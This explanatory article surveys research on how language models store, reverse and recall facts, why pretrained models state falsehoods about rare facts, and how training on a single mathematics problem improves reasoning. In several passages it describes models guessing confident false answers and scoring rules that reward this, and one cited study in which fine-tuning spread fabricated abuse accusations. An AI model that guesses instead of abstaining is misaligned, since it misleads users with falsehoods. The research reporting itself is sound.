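| Five, in different wordings but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different wordings and different orders | 96.6% |

The amount of training was the same in each case, so the improvement can't come from extra training. With five biographies per person, the model read each one only about 108 times. Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their words. A single random order was worse than the standard one, probably because the birth date no longer followed the name in every biography.

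### Where the model stores Anya's employer

To explain these results, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each fact from the model's activations at different points in a biography. The probes were linear except for a small adjustment to how the model represents its input.

When the model was trained on one biography per person, probes could not find Anya's employer in the activations after her name, birth date, birth city or university. At each of these points, they identified the start of the employer's name in about 2% of cases, hardly better than always guessing the most common one. Their accuracy rose to almost 100% only after the words "She had a professional role at", immediately before the employer's name.

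The model had apparently learned that somebody born on that date, in that city, who went to that university, works for Meta. That rule is enough to recite the text. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities give about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so a birth date and city together identify a person more than 99% of the time. The name would work just as well, but nothing in the training makes the model rely on it instead. A question about Anya's employer contains her name and none of the other details, so the model lacks the information it needs to retrieve the answer.

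When each person had five varied and shuffled biographies, probes could recover all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. After "Anya Briar Forger originated from", the next word is her birth city, yet the activations already contained her employer. This happens because shuffling can put the employer before or after any other fact, so only the name always precedes it. For about 60% of people, the employer comes first in at least one biography, where the name is the only clue. A model that links the employer to the name can predict the employer in every version.

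A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Allen-Zhu and Li also compared the probes with the model's answers. They gave each model only a person's name and tested whether a probe could read the six facts from the model's internal activations. Across the different sets of biographies, the probes' accuracy closely matched that of the fine-tuned model's answers. Fine-tuning could bring out a fact only if pretraining had already linked it to the name.

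Replacing "she" with the full name in every sentence also strengthened the link. Even when each person had only one biography, in the standard order, this change let probes identify the employer in more than half of cases well before the text mentioned it.

### When one biography is enough

Two changes to the training data let a model answer questions about people when it had only one biography of each. One was to mix the questions into pretraining instead of saving them for later. A model trained on all the biographies, together with questions about half the people, correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. It first learned the answers from the questions, then connected them with the same people's biographies, and only later learned to answer questions about people who weren't in its training questions. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying past exam papers before the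 textbook.

The other change was to add biographies of another 100,000 people, whom the researchers called celebrities. Each celebrity had five biographies, varied in wording and shuffled, while each of the original people still had one, with the facts in random order. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities only, the model answered 86.8% of questions about the original people correctly, compared with 4.4% without the celebrities. With more realistic biographies written by a language model, adding the celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%.

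The celebrities' biographies contained no information about the original people. Yet probes showed that adding these biographies made the model link the original people's facts more directly to their names, so a model learns from varied text a way of storing facts that also works for facts it reads in only one wording. The added text has to be similar to the original biographies, because the benefit was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats, and adding Wikipedia articles and books instead did not help.

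Allen-Zhu and Li therefore advise developers to rewrite rare but important texts before pretraining. A small language model can do this, because rephrasing and reordering sentences does not require knowing the facts. They also recommend including more questions and answers in pretraining, since fine-tuning may come too late.

However, variety can slow learning. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained small transformers on 100 artificial facts, each a pair of symbols inside a longer sequence. They used ten kinds of surrounding sequence and varied how many of them each fact appeared in. With more variety, the networks took longer to learn the facts in familiar surroundings. When training was short, moderate variety gave the best recall in unfamiliar surroundings, and high variety gave better recall only with longer training. With very little variety, some networks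 never learned to recall the facts in new surroundings, however long they trained.

When the researchers reused the input and output layers of a network trained on varied data, the remaining layers could learn a solution that generalised, even from data with little variety. A good solution therefore existed for such data, but ordinary training did not find it.

### Twenty facts in sequence

Developers often want to add facts to an existing model. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the models either on the same statement in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences of the fact.

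They then asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The right answer is that it would melt, because liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C. An answer had to reach this conclusion to pass strict grading, but only had to state the fact to pass lenient grading. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model can state a fact but not use it.

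The difference was 26 to 28 percentage points after training on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. Eight times as much training on the repeated statement brought no consistent improvement on the harder questions. Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences of the fact, which might have given them an unfair advantage. In a separate test, training only on varied ways of recalling and rewording the fact still reduced the difference from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

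Variety mattered even more when the researchers taught the smaller model 20 facts one after another. They then tested it on the first 19 with strict grading. It answered 1% of the questions correctly after training on repeated statements, and 46% after training on varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

A fact might last longer if the model first learned it from varied examples. To test this, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, choosing the type of training separately for each stage. The table gives the model's accuracy on questions about the first fact after training on all ten others.

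| Training on the first fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts helped the model retain the first one, raising accuracy on it by 37.6 points on average. The type of training on the first fact made no clear difference.

A possible reason, based on the model's wrong answers, is that repeating one sentence teaches a model to produce that sentence whatever the question is. Some facts from the repeated-statement training could no longer be used for any question, and in 69% of its wrong answers about them, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. These older facts had not entirely disappeared, because the model still gave their original statements a higher probability than before it learned them, typically keeping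 about 69% of the increase.

Variety may not explain all of the improvement. Training on a repeated sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this difference. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on a set of unrelated tasks had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3% after 20 facts.

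### The reversal curse

A language model that learns a fact in one direction may be unable to use it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description, the models could not name the director. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the right name was no more likely than random words.

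The experiment requires a fact that is true in both directions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping two names does not always produce a valid statement. The valid reverse of "Plato taught Aristotle" is "Aristotle was Plato's student", since "Aristotle taught Plato" is false.

The way language models train offers a likely explanation. For a sentence that begins with the name, the loss is

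−log P(name) − log P(description | name)

The second term falls as the model gets better at predicting the description from the name. Neither term depends on P(name | description), the probability needed to answer the reversed question, so training on this sentence does not directly teach the model to answer that question.

In a companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found the same problem with their biographies. Models that answered questions about Anya well could almost never name her when given her birth date, birth city and other details. Using larger models or more varied biographies did not help unless some texts put the details before the name. Even with its sentences shuffled, every biography still began with a name.

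*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) suggests that the problem was hard to notice because most common facts appear on the internet in both directions. It proposes also training on reversed copies of the text, with names kept intact. This reduced the problem and in some cases eliminated it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success rate on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing the training data. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn reversals from such data, which counts against the view that the transformer's design makes them impossible.

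Another remedy is to hide some words of a sentence and train the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares this with ordinary next-word training. The models were shown most facts in both directions, so that they could learn that such relations are reversible, and were tested on facts they had seen in only one direction. Models with ordinary training still gave almost no correct answers. On the invented celebrities, a model that filled in hidden words scored 86.4%, and a next-word model trained on a version of this exercise scored 45.0%.

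Success depended on hiding the name that the reversed question asks for. When the researchers never hid it, accuracy dropped to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. This result fits the explanation based on the loss, since a model needs practice at predicting the name from the description.

These methods may not give a model a single, more general version of the fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. They then trained a linear probe on the differences between pairs of activations to distinguish a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts. For each training method, the probe could not distinguish reversals from at least one kind of ordinary pair. The models seem to have stored each fact twice, once for each direction, much as the networks that combined facts in two steps needed a second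 copy for the second step. The two versions could still have a nonlinear connection.

### The same facts in the prompt

Language models can easily reverse a fact that is in their prompt, the text they receive along with the question. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning the model Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity facts with putting the whole training set in its prompt. In both cases, the model then had to choose which of four names matched a description.

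The model's accuracy was almost perfect with the facts in the prompt but near zero after fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had seen at the end of training sentences, whatever the description, but the right name had appeared only at the beginning of its sentence.

The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning also did better than chance at reversals when the facts belonged to a larger system of related facts. For example, if a model has read that birds include eagles, sentences about eagles having wings may help it conclude that an eagle is a bird. Both methods had difficulty when all the model knew about a category was the larger category it belonged to.

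The researchers put the training texts in a language model's prompt, asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions from them, and added these to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on the larger set, the model answered the celebrity reversals about as accurately as it did with the facts in its prompt, and it did better in several other tests. This is the same remedy as rewriting biographies, except that the added texts also state what follows from the original ones.

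Rewriting works only for questions that somebody anticipates. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem with a term from experiments on rats. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty walks past food and water in a maze without touching them. When it later gets hungry, it goes straight to the food. It learned where the food was before it needed any, which psychologists call latent learning.

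Language models often fail to reverse a fact that they learned in only one wording. Suppose a model was trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and on the question of whom Plato taught. It can answer that question without the sentence in its prompt, and it can say who taught Aristotle if the sentence is there. But without the sentence or any training on the reversed question, it usually can't say who taught Aristotle, even though it can recall the fact and can reverse it when prompted with it.

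The proposed remedy is to retrieve a relevant training text and put it back in the prompt. The researchers trained small transformers on about 20,000 artificial relations and almost as many of their reversals, then tested them on the 200 reversals left out of training. Accuracy was close to zero without retrieval and very high with it. Retrieval also helped in a task with secret codes, where networks had been trained on the full definition of a code but had never used some of its entries. In a maze, it helped simulated agents reach objects that they had often passed but never had as a goal, although the agents were still far from reliable.

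These experiments show what retrieval could achieve if the search always succeeded. The researchers chose the texts and included at least one relevant one, whereas a real system has to find the right text. Retrieval also depended on whether the network could use the text it was given. When no training document contained both a relation and its reverse, accuracy on the reversed questions was about 12%, even with the right text in the prompt.

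### Stating a fact before using it

A model can sometimes supply the missing text itself by writing down what it remembers before it answers. In their companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model until it could give everybody's birth month perfectly, then fine-tuned it to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After 25,000 examples, it still failed on people outside those examples unless it wrote down the month first. They also trained models to say which of two people ranked higher on a fact with 100 possible values in a fixed order. Unless the models stated the facts first, they did little better than guessing, even after 2.5 million examples.

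*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 larger models for such failures, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts in their original context. Without writing their reasoning first, they could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them. Reasoning helped models recall 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

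Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests, but counted as knowing it only if it correctly answered all four questions about it, two of them reversed. Comparisons between kinds of fact are more informative. The strongest models had stored facts from little-read pages almost as often as facts from popular ones, but their recall of the facts from little-read pages was often more than 25 percentage points lower. This would be expected if rare facts appear in fewer wordings, although the study did not measure the wordings in the training data. When a model cannot recall such a fact, it may give a false answer.

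Reversed questions were also harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer itself, but not when it could choose from several options. The models therefore had some information linking the two names in the reverse direction, which is more than the fine-tuned models in the celebrity experiment showed. The training data for these larger models may have included many of the facts in both directions.

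### Making rote-learned facts usable

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that a model can use facts it has learned by rote. They first had a model memorise invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol, for example "Gene Finley", the symbol, then "Cody Ross". Each of five relations, such as "mother" or "author", had its own symbol and 100 pairs. They then taught the model what the symbols meant by fine-tuning it on ordinary questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

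After memorising the pairs over 20 repetitions, the model answered 36% of questions in new wordings correctly. The researchers then fine-tuned it once on 50 of the 100 pairs for each relation, using a single wording, and its accuracy rose to 76%. Accuracy also improved on the pairs they had left out and on questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. In one test with facts about authors, fine-tuning on a single pair and a single question raised accuracy to about 75%. All eight models tested improved substantially, including some with 14 billion weights.

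More thorough memorisation led to better results. Models trained on the author facts six times reached 89% after fine-tuning, and those trained on them ten times reached 98%, although both groups could already recite every pair. This suggests that repetition alone does not make a fact unusable.

This seems to contradict the biography experiment, where 1,350 repetitions did not help. The results probably differ because of what came before the fact in the training text. In Wu and colleagues' pairs, only the person's name and the symbol preceded the answer, so the model had to link the answer to the name and could not rely on a birth date or university. Varying the biographies also made the model link facts to the name. In the single biographies, birth dates also directly followed the name, and the model got a third of them right. Wu and colleagues also started with models that had already read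 a great deal of ordinary text and could answer questions, while Allen-Zhu and Li trained theirs only on biographies.

Without the symbol, a model could memorise the pairs, but later fine-tuning did not make the facts usable. The symbol gave all the facts of one kind a common label, so the model had to learn the label's meaning only once. Ordinary text rarely provides such a consistent label. The same method can spread falsehoods. After a model had memorised 100 pairs of mothers and children, the researchers fine-tuned it on statements that 50 of the mothers abused their children. The model then made the same accusation against the other 50, while still answering the original question correctly.

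Reversals remained difficult. After the researchers trained a model on the reversed form of some of the "mother" facts, its accuracy on the rest rose from 0% to only 26%. On questions that combined two facts, more memorisation raised accuracy from 14% to 36%. When the facts were in the prompt, the model correctly answered all of the reversed questions and 95% of the combined ones.

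## Facts that appear once in the training text and the rate of false answers

A language model may be unable to use a fact it has read in only one wording, and people also ask about facts that its training text never mentioned. A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair. But if it has never read a person's birthday, it can only guess or say that it doesn't know.

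Researchers call facts that follow no rule, such as birthdays, arbitrary. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) showed that, under certain conditions, the share of arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in the training text sets a minimum for how often a pretrained model states falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

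### Estimating what the text leaves out

The argument uses an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. In a series of observations, the share of observations that are of things seen exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will be something new.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are for people whose birthday is mentioned only once. The Good-Turing estimate is then 200/1,000, so there is about a 20% chance that the next mention will be for a person whose birthday has not appeared before. To see why, imagine that one of the 1,000 mentions, picked at random, had arrived last. It would have been new if and only if it was one of the 200.

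Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, and Kalai and Vempala call it the monofact rate. Kalai and colleagues quote a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is within 16 percentage points of the true probability for 1,000 mentions, and within about half a point for a million.

If questions about birthdays follow the same distribution as mentions of birthdays in the training text, about 20% of the questions will concern someone whose birthday is missing from that text. A model that guesses these dates at random will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so just under 20% of all its answers will be false.

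A model can reach this error rate even if it correctly recalls the 200 birthdays that appear once in its training text. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues describe a learner that recalls every birthday in its training text and makes errors only about people whose birthdays don't appear there. The 200 single mentions are used only to estimate how many questions will concern such people.

### The lower bound

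For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues proved that with at least 99% probability

share of false answers ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, w is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The table gives the minimum for a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model.

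| Training examples | Third term | Minimum share of false answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 | none |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 18.9% |

For the 1,000 mentions in the example, the third term is greater than 1, so the theorem proves nothing in this case and 20% is only an estimate.

The proof divides answers into high-rated ones, to which the model gives a probability above 1/364, and low-rated ones, which are all the others. The model has never read the birthdays in about 20% of new, true text, so it has no reason to rate the right date above the others, and those answers are low-rated. A calibrated model, in the sense used here, produces low-rated answers as often as they occur in real text, so about 20% of its output is low-rated too. For each question, only two low-rated answers can be acceptable, the right date and "I don't know", and each has a probability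 of at most 1/364. Together they make up at most about 0.5% of the output, and the rest of the 20% is false. A model that instead gives one date a high rating for someone it has never read about nearly always picks the wrong date.

The calibration error δ is the difference between the two shares, and pretraining tends to make it small. If high-rated answers were too rare or too common in the model's output, scaling all their probabilities up or down would lower the loss. In tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after later training.

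An uncalibrated model can avoid false answers. Suppose a model gives every birthday that appears in its training text and otherwise answers "I don't know", although that text never contains this answer about birthdays. All the model's answers are high-rated, compared with about 80% of real text, so δ is about 20% and the bound falls to zero. The model states no falsehoods but predicts text badly. A calibrated model answers "I don't know" only about as often as that answer appears in its training text, which may be hardly ever. The result therefore applies to models straight after pretraining, and neither paper claims that false answers are inevitable after later training.

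The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions in use have the same mix as in training. Errors in the text should only raise the rate of false answers. A distribution shift breaks the assumption about the mix. If half of all questions concern people whose birthdays the text never mentions, a model that guesses when it doesn't know gets about half of its answers wrong, although the singleton rate is still 20%.

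Some well-known errors need another explanation. Language models have often invented references to books and articles, but most titles appear many times, in catalogues, author pages and other articles. A large training text therefore omits few titles, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why models must invent references. They suggest limited capacity may be one cause. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the correct count follows from a rule. A related model that reasons step by step got it right.

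### Why later training can preserve guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests work against this. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess at an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who tune or choose models by their scores on such tests will favour models that guess.

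Fine-tuning can also raise the rate of false answers directly. Kalai and colleagues cite 2024 work in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the rate and later raised it. The rise may occur because a model trained to answer questions about facts it hasn't stored learns to answer whether or not it has stored the answer.

Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

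p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. An answer with an even chance of being right is then worth 0.5 − 4.5 = −4 points on average, so the model does better to abstain. They want the main tests to adopt this rule, because a separate test of honesty would carry little weight against many tests that reward guessing.

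### Testing the link

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained bigram models, which generate each item using only the one before it, on 10,000 facts, each listing a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%.

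A rate of 50% is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts calibration error, which also rose. But a bigram model chooses the year from the genre alone, so it can also produce false statements by joining parts of two true facts. The experiment therefore supports the predicted trend better than it supports the explanation.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies and again found fewer false statements when fewer biographies appeared only once. They then deliberately made the models badly calibrated by repeating some of the training examples. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. But the two models in the GPT-2 family improved by 8% to 10% when the repetition came at the start of training, and got worse when it came at the end.

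These rates were measured on text that the models generated without being asked a question. A model can lower such a rate by writing more often about the people in the repeated biographies, but this does not help a user who asks about anyone else. Accuracy on direct questions stayed at about its level before the repetition, while it continued to improve under ordinary training.

### Saying something new

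Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, a theoretical paper revised in May 2026, found that bad calibration is not enough to prevent false statements. The risk depends on innovation, their name for the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model has to innovate if many facts are missing from its training text, but a badly calibrated one may innovate too, and false statements then follow with high probability. A model that never innovates makes no false statements, since the theory assumes that everything in the training data is true.

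The reason is an assumption taken from Kalai and Vempala, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If a share q of them are true, then on average the rate of false statements is

innovation × (1 − q)

and q is tiny when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound had become weaker as the training set grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava proved that more data alone can't eliminate false statements while the model still innovates.

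The assumption rules out generalisation, because it means nothing a model has learned can help it tell which unseen statements are true. It suits birthdays but not chemistry, where known compounds make some new ones more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced it with the assumption that the training data make some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true. If each of these has a 50% chance of being true, a model that states them produces on average one falsehood per discovery, and if the chance is 10%, it produces nine.

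To test this, they trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would have a given effect. The correct answers in the tests dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models consistently gave more correct new answers when their training sets had more facts that appeared only once, and the variety of the training data did not explain the difference. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated. A high singleton rate can therefore lead to more true statements as well as more false ones, if the facts follow patterns that a model can learn.

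### How current models do on rare facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests how much models recall without looking anything up, using questions at seven levels of obscurity. The harder questions include when a little-known institution was founded and what a rarely cited computer scientist works on. Leading models answer nearly everything on the two easiest levels. On the sixth, GPT-5.5 scored 67%, GPT-5 44% and Claude Opus 4.7 20%. On the seventh, the best models scored between 22% and 28%, partly through lucky guesses. Low scores are expected on that level because Li used models' failures to sort the questions, and the seventh level begins where Gemini 3.1 Pro failed.

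Among models with published sizes, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that this is because arbitrary facts can't be compressed. Storing one founding year out of about 500 possibilities takes roughly nine bits, however well designed the model is. Li cites studies from 2023 that had already found that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size.

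Developers seldom publish their training data, which makes it harder to measure how accuracy depends on how often a fact occurred in training. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which covers 32 models, instead uses counts from a public collection of text, and presents its findings on frequency only as associations. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses the number of views of a fact's Wikipedia page. The table gives its results for Gemini 3 Pro.

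| Wikipedia pages | Facts stored | Stored facts recalled without reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% | 11.3 points |
| Least-viewed fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% | 20.1 points |

Reasoning before answering helped most with the rarer facts here, but in Li's test it stopped helping at the most obscure level. This is probably because Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts, while many of Li's most obscure facts are not stored in any model, and reasoning can't recover an arbitrary fact that the model hasn't stored.

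Li's scoring gives no credit for "I don't know", so it penalises caution in the way Kalai and colleagues describe. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% and the later Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li attributes the drop more to the later model declining to answer more often than to a loss of knowledge.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026, accounts for abstention. Its questions come from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to a confidence target of 50%. The table compares the model with the highest net score and the one with the most right answers. Some percentages are calculated from the published scores, and all are rounded.

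| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered, or only partly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but on about two thirds of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The figure was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and only 4% for a related model, Gemini 4 Argon. Which model ranks first therefore depends on the scoring rule. With a penalty of nine points per wrong answer, the same answers would score about 18 points per 100 questions for Gemini 4 Carbon and about −130 for Claude Fable 5.1, although a model told about the penalty might abstain more often.

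Search can supply facts that a model has not stored or cannot recall. Li cites work from 2023 in which models were unreliable on less popular facts but succeeded when they could retrieve a relevant text. But some facts are not in any source that a search can reach. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards the model for guessing.

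## Training on a single mathematics problem

A language model can't work out a stranger's birthday, but it may be able to solve a new mathematics problem, because the same methods solve many problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a single problem, which improved their answers to hundreds of others. One model improved almost as much as it did when trained on 1,209 problems. This result is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a network can only memorise an example it sees alone, but researchers disagree about what the model learns from the single problem.

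### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Nobody shows it a worked solution. A program compares the final answer with a stored one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The model makes eight attempts at a time, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

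where r is the attempt's own reward. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. If two of the eight are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

Wang and colleagues also added a small entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. They filled each training batch with 128 copies of the same problem, so the model made 1,024 attempts at it in every step.

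### The problem and the scores

In one of the problems, the pressure P of wind on a sail is P = kAV³, where A is the sail's area and V is the wind's speed. A wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet of sail, and the model has to find the speed that exerts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The first set of numbers gives k = 1/256. The second gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.7, and the stored answer of 12.8 is slightly wrong.

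The main model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, specialises in mathematics and has 1.5 billion weights. Even before this training, it usually got every step right up to the cube root. Of its 128 attempts, 57.8% gave the answer 12.7 and 6.3% gave 12.8. The table shows its percentage accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Test | Questions | Before training | Wind problem only | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
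| MATH500 | 500 | 36.0 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 28.1 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 8.1 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 22.2 | 33.5 | 33.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Average | | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |

Training on a geometry problem about a circle gave slightly better results, with 73.6% on MATH500 and an average of 35.7%. Training on both problems gave 74.8% and 36.6%. Training on the circle problem alone also raised accuracy on the easier of two sets of school science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

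The researchers reported the version of each model with the best average on these same tests, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are. They had also chosen the wind problem by training on all 1,209 problems and picking the one on which accuracy varied most. But 12 of the 14 problems they tried one at a time raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points, so a large gain did not depend on choosing that problem. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points. One of these had a wrong stored answer and the other was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward.

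### Improvement after the problem is solved

The model was already giving the stored answer to the wind problem almost every time before step 100, but its average test score rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the circle problem, the score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, also long after the model had learned the answer.

After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, the model's text on the wind problem turned into gibberish in several languages, mixed with pieces of the correct calculation, but it still ended with the stored answer. This overfitting did not spread to the test problems, where the same model wrote readable solutions and scored 74% on MATH500 at step 1,860.

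Once every attempt is right, the advantages are zero, so the reward no longer provides a training signal. However, the entropy bonus keeps the attempts varied, which leads to occasional errors. A single wrong attempt among eight has an advantage of −2.65, so training pushes strongly against it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model keeps trying new ways of writing solutions, and that training discourages those that give the wrong answer to the one training problem. They did not test this directly, but without the entropy bonus the model improved little after step 150.

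The late improvement resembles the delayed generalisation in grokking. Weight decay often shortens that delay, but it made no clear difference here. The model reached 71.8% on MATH500 without weight decay and 71.4% with it. Most of the gain from the wind problem also came early.

Later studies found smaller gains late in training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained the same model on eight randomly chosen problems. It gained 29.7 points on MATH500 before its training score levelled off at step 302, and at most 1.5 points afterwards. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that, with a full set of training problems, test scores levelled off early while training scores kept rising.

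### Answer format

Much of the improvement comes from how the model presents its answers. The scoring program looks for a final answer inside a marked box, and before training, the model produced a box in only 60% of its MATH500 answers. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it on the wind problem with a reward for any readable final answer, right or wrong. This raised its MATH500 score to 65.4% and its average to 29.2%. Training can therefore produce about 80% of the MATH500 gain, and two thirds of the average gain, without checking whether the answer is right.

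Rewarding only the right answer added 7.4 points on MATH500, although the model used boxes about as often. Training also led the model to produce the right answer more often, whether or not it was boxed. The researchers used a second language model to look for the right answer anywhere in the text, and this check found it in 35.8% of the MATH500 answers before training and 74.6% after 1,860 steps. Training may have helped by reducing repetition. Up to about 40% of the original model's answers to this test ended in repeated text, which could prevent it from reaching a result.

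A model can also improve without any change to its weights. When the researchers put the wind problem and a solution written by the model in the prompt, the MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 59.0%. For a version with 7 billion weights, it rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% that version reached after training on the problem. The example can't have taught the model much mathematics, so it must mostly have led the model to use what it already knew.

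Format matters less for some newer models. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on 5,000 mathematics problems. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of answers, while format errors fell from 1.8% to 0.6%. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning even when a model makes few format errors, although this experiment did not train on a single problem.

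### Exploration and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues also tried the entropy bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers. After 20 steps, the MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. With more training, the output became random and accuracy fell to zero. The early gain was about as large as the gain from a format reward, and the researchers suspect it had the same cause.

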